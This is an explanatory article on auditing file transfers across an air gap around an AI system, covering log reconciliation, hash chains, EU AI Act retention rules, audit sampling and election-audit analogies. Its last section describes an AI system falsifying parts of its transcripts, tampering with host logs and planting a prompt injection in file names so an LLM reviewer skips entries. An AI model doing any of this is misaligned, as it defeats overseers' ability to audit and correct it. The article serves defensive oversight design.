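The opposite result, where 39 files leave and 40 arrive, is more worrying. A missing file may have been lost by accident, but an extra one means that someone or something added it on the way, or that it left the room without being logged.

A carrier can remove one file and add another without changing the total, so 40 files leaving and 40 arriving is weak evidence that they are the same files. Comparing the hashes of the files sent and received exposes the swap, because each list has one hash that the other lacks.

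Reconciliation works only if the logs are independent. A dishonest carrier who fills in both can make them agree. They can also agree without any dishonesty if a clerk in the reviewers' building copies the sender's manifest into the log without examining the disc. The second log then lists the same 40 files as the first, whatever is on the disc. The receiving software should hash the disc's contents before it opens the manifest.

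A file absent from both logs produces no mismatch either. This can happen when someone takes their own USB stick into the room and plugs it into a computer that doesn't record new devices. Counting the storage devices helps a little, though it can't detect one that someone brought from home. The carrier uses 28 discs a week, so after three weeks a box of 100 should have 16 left. If it has 15, someone has used, broken or taken a disc without logging it.

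### Chaining the entries

Anyone who can edit a log can falsify past entries, for example by changing the hash in last month's entry to match a file they swapped. Chained records make this harder, because each entry's hash covers the hash of the entry before it.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, uses such a chain for its own log. If eᵢ is the content of entry number i, the hash of that entry is

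hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, i, eᵢ)

The software writes each entry's content in a fixed format before hashing it, so the same entry always gives the same hash. To check the log, a program starts from a known first value, recalculates every hash in order, and reports the first one that doesn't match. It can also distinguish between a missing number, a wrong link to the previous entry and altered content.

If someone changes entry 212 in a log of 300 entries, its hash no longer matches its content. The forger can recalculate the hash, but then has to update the copy stored in entry 213, which changes that entry's hash, and so on through entry 300. A computer doing ten million hashes a second finishes all 89 in about nine millionths of a second, and the resulting chain is consistent. Deleting the last ten entries is even easier, because the remaining 290 already form a valid chain.

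The chain is therefore useful only if someone else holds a copy of its latest hash. A forger who rewrites entries 212 to 300 ends up with a different final hash and can't change the copy to match. *aiAuthZ* recommends keeping the copy in outside storage that allows additions but no changes. It acknowledges that comparing the chain with this copy is the only way to detect a full rewrite by someone with enough access.

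In the example, the locked room's latest hash could go out in every signed manifest, and the reviewers' latest hash could come back the same way. Each side would then have evidence if the other altered an entry already covered by a shared hash. But an entry made at 17:05 has no outside protection until the 09:00 trip, so someone in the room has nearly 16 hours to alter it unnoticed.

If one company employs people on both sides, it matters who holds the copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log run by the organisation under audit may reveal tampering, but auditors still have to trust that organisation. It proposes recording the hashes on a blockchain, a ledger copied across many independent computers, while keeping the sensitive records private. It acknowledges that a trusted timestamping service or a public log could do much the same. For a channel that produces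 a few 64-character hashes a day, emailing them to an outside auditor is probably enough.

Chaining can't show that the log is complete, because the chain stays valid if nobody records a transfer. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a similar system for AI agents and states the same limit. The system protects the events that reach the recorder but doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it.

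### How long to keep it

Some sites in the European Union will soon have to keep logs under the AI Act, which has special rules for high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as remote biometric identification, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, so putting it behind an air gap does not change its status.

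*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified the results.

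The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 19 sets the same minimum for companies that supply such systems, according to Driouich and colleagues.

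None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, sets the start at 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. Older guides, including IAPP's, give 2 August 2026. A system already on the market when the rules start is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

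The regulation also lets the AI Office, the EU's own AI regulator, order companies it supervises to retain data and documents. The office can fine those that supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. METR's researchers had neither power when they depended on the records OpenAI chose to give them.

Articles 12 and 26 concern the AI system's own events and don't mention carried files. A site could comply with both and still have no record of who took a disc out of the room. Keeping a transfer log for longer than six months takes little storage, because 28 deliveries a week for 26 weeks make 728 entries, or less than 1 MB at 1 kB each.

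The files take up more space and may contain personal data that the site has to erase. *aiAuthZ* handles this by encrypting the content and storing it separately from the fields the chain covers. After the retention period, the software clears the content but leaves the entry, and records the erasure as a new entry. An auditor can still verify the chain and see what someone decided, but can no longer read the file.

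### How many transfers to check

Auditors who can't examine every transfer draw some at random. Suppose a share p of all transfers is bad and the auditor recognises a bad one on sight. Each random check misses with probability 1 − p, so all n checks miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of transfers are bad, 50 checks have about a 39% chance of catching at least one, and reaching a 95% chance takes 299 checks. Dividing three by the share of bad transfers gives a quick estimate of the number of checks needed for 95%.

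Real auditors don't recognise every bad transfer. If they recognise a fraction d of them, p becomes p × d in the formula. The table includes a d of 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The testers were doing a different job from auditors, so that row is only an illustration.

| Share of transfers that are bad | Bad ones the auditor recognises | Chance that 50 checks catch one | Checks needed for 95% |
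|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 99.5% | 29 |
| 1% | All | 39% | 299 |
| 1% | Half | 22% | 598 |
| 1% | 13.6% | 7% | About 2,200 |
| 0.1% | All | 5% | 2,995 |

The drop from 39% to 7% comes entirely from the auditor's ability to recognise a problem, so better training or tools may help more than a larger sample.

A clean result is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 50 checks find nothing, and the auditor would have recognised any bad transfer, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of transfers are bad. A 6% rate would be disastrous on a channel that installs software.

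The formula assumes that the log is much longer than the sample. The locked room has only about 120 deliveries in a 30-day month, counting both directions. If exactly one is bad, checking 50 deliveries has a 42% chance of including it, and reaching a 95% chance takes 114 checks, so the auditor might as well check all 120, as the Australian Signals Directorate requires for SECRET and TOP SECRET systems. Spreading 299 checks over a year comes to about 25 a month, but the auditor may then discover a bad transfer eleven months late.

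As with OpenAI's transcripts, the auditors should draw the sample themselves. Random checks are a poor way to find rare, serious problems. Key changes and approvals to install code make up a small part of the log, so an auditor can check all of them and sample the rest.

### Checking the content, as elections do

Election officials have long had to audit results that people carry by hand. In many US counties, voters mark paper ballots and feed them into a scanner at the polling place. When voting ends, poll workers take out the memory card that holds the totals and drive it to the county's counting office in a sealed container. A form records the number on the seal and everyone who had custody of the card.

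The form can show that the card arrived on time in an unbroken container, but the totals on the card may still be wrong. The scanner also prints its totals on a paper tape, which officials can compare with the figures from the card. This catches a card that someone changed on the way, but the same machine produces both the tape and the card, so both can be wrong in the same way.

In December 2005, the Finnish programmer Harri Hursti demonstrated this in Leon County, Florida, by altering a scanner's memory card before a mock election with eight ballots. Two ballots were marked yes and six no, but the scanner reported seven yes and one no, and the county's central computer accepted that result from the card. Before the voting, the scanner had printed the usual report showing that its count started at zero.

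Counting the eight pieces of paper exposed the change immediately. Many states now require officials to draw some ballots or batches at random after an election, have people read them, and compare the results with the machine count. A risk-limiting audit also sets a maximum chance, often 5% or 10%, of letting a wrong outcome stand. Officials draw more ballots until the evidence is strong enough, and if it never is, they count them all.

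The sampling formula gives a rough estimate of how many ballots an audit needs to check. Suppose 100,000 people vote and the reported winner leads by 2,000 votes. Switching a vote from one candidate to the other changes the lead by two, so the outcome can be wrong only if the machine misread at least 1,000 ballots, or 1%. If it did, comparing 299 random ballots with the machine's record of each would have a 95% chance of finding at least one misread ballot. Actual audits use slightly different formulas, partly because they must allow for a few harmless errors.

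This works because the ballots are evidence that the machine didn't create. An audit can't detect a fraud in which someone replaces both the ballots and the card, so officials keep the ballots under seal and compare their number with the number of people who signed in to vote, which is another form of reconciliation.

Nobody seems to have tried an equivalent audit on a hand-carried channel with an AI system, but it would be fairly easy. The reviewers would keep a copy of the original program and of every change they approve. Once a month, they would apply the approved changes in order and hash the result. An auditor would then take the storage drive from the locked room, connect it to an unrelated computer that only reads it, and hash the program installed on the drive. If the two hashes differ, something got in without approval or someone made a mistake, even if every log entry looks correct.

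The comparison has a weakness that ballots don't, because a reviewer may have approved a change without reading it, while voters mark their own ballots and know what they meant.

### Routes that nobody declared

Inspectors usually check that a computer is isolated by looking for cables and wireless connections. If there are none, the computer is isolated at that moment. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, argues that this kind of inspection misses the crossings that matter, because a storage device connects the two sides only briefly.

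An audit is more useful if it counts every route that is ever open, because an inspector who arrives at a random time can easily miss one that opens briefly. If a disc is in the locked-room computer for ten minutes on each of the two daily trips, the inspector has a 98.6% chance of finding the drive empty. Other routes may include a technician's laptop, a USB stick with updates for the malware scanner, a backup drive that goes to another building and a printer sent out for repair. Each can carry files in or out, and the transfer log may not list any of them.

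Takashita recommends listing every route and inspecting each device when it crosses. An inspection before someone loads the device, or after the computer has read it, takes just as much work and prevents nothing. The site schedules the trips on a hand-carried channel, so it can always inspect at the right moment if it knows about the route. Making fewer trips reduces the number of inspections but delays the reviewers' answers.

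The argument about air gaps is a derivation and includes no new measurements, but Takashita tested the general idea on software by planting eight security holes in a trading program. An existing check that searched for forbidden names caught two. A new tool that traced every path through the program and checked each against a list of permitted paths caught all eight. This is modest evidence because Takashita wrote both the program and the tool.

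A second test is more useful to an auditor. When Takashita ran the tool on a note-taking program, it found only three of the 11 functions that could reach something dangerous. It missed the others because this program used two features that the first one didn't. An auditor's list of routes can be incomplete in the same way, and the list won't show what is missing. Watching the room for a few ordinary days and talking to the cleaners and technicians may turn up routes that managers have forgotten.

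Many operating systems also record each storage device that someone connects. If that record lists a stick that isn't in the transfer log, the auditor has found an undeclared crossing. A printout or a photograph of the screen leaves no such record.

### Files that nobody understood

A file can have a complete log entry, a valid signature and matching hashes on both sides, and still contain something nobody noticed. Automatic auditing can make this worse if it examines only what people write about their controls. Driouich and colleagues built an AI tool that reads companies' answers to compliance questionnaires and identifies what is missing. On 41 answers about nine AI systems, it was right every time about whether the reported log retention period was long enough, which requires only comparing a number with six months. But a company that gave a false figure would have passed, because the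 tool never sees the logs.

To test whether reviewers understood what they approved, an auditor can pick some approved files at random and have another reviewer repeat the review without knowing the first decision. This takes far longer than checking the log. If the room sends out 60 deliveries a month with 15,000 words in each, one person reading 75,000 words a day would need twelve working days to reread everything, or two days to repeat one review in six. The auditor could also ask the original reviewer to explain a change from memory, although an honest reviewer may have forgotten a routine change after a month.

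The site can use disagreements between the first and second reviews to estimate roughly how often a single review goes wrong, though both can miss the same thing.

### Logs that the system can influence

Unlike most things auditors examine, an AI system may write part of the evidence. In the example, it writes the covering report, the names of its files and perhaps the reason for each transfer. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agent transcripts they evaluated contained small falsified parts.

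Chaining doesn't help with a record that was false when the software stored it. A false entry's hash is as valid as a true one's, and an outside copy preserves the falsehood. An auditor therefore has to know where each field came from. The time and the hash can come from the scanning computer, which the AI system can't reach, and the carrier's name can come from a door pass. If the AI system supplied the reason for the transfer, the log should label it as the system's account.

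A log kept on the host computer is less reliable than one kept on a separate computer, because a system that takes control of the host can change what the logging software records. But the separate computer records only what crosses the gap, not what the system does inside the room. An auditor who needs that information has to use the host's log, and can check it against something the system doesn't control, such as an electricity meter. If the log shows no activity overnight but the meter shows the processors running at full power, the log is incomplete.

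The system can also influence the auditor. Sites with long logs will probably have a language model read them, as METR's researchers did with the transcripts. The system could then put a prompt injection in a file name or a stated reason to make the model skip an entry. Ordinary software should do the checks that need no judgement, such as matching hashes and finding missing numbers. If a model reads the rest, a person can read the original files for a random sample of the entries it passed as harmless.
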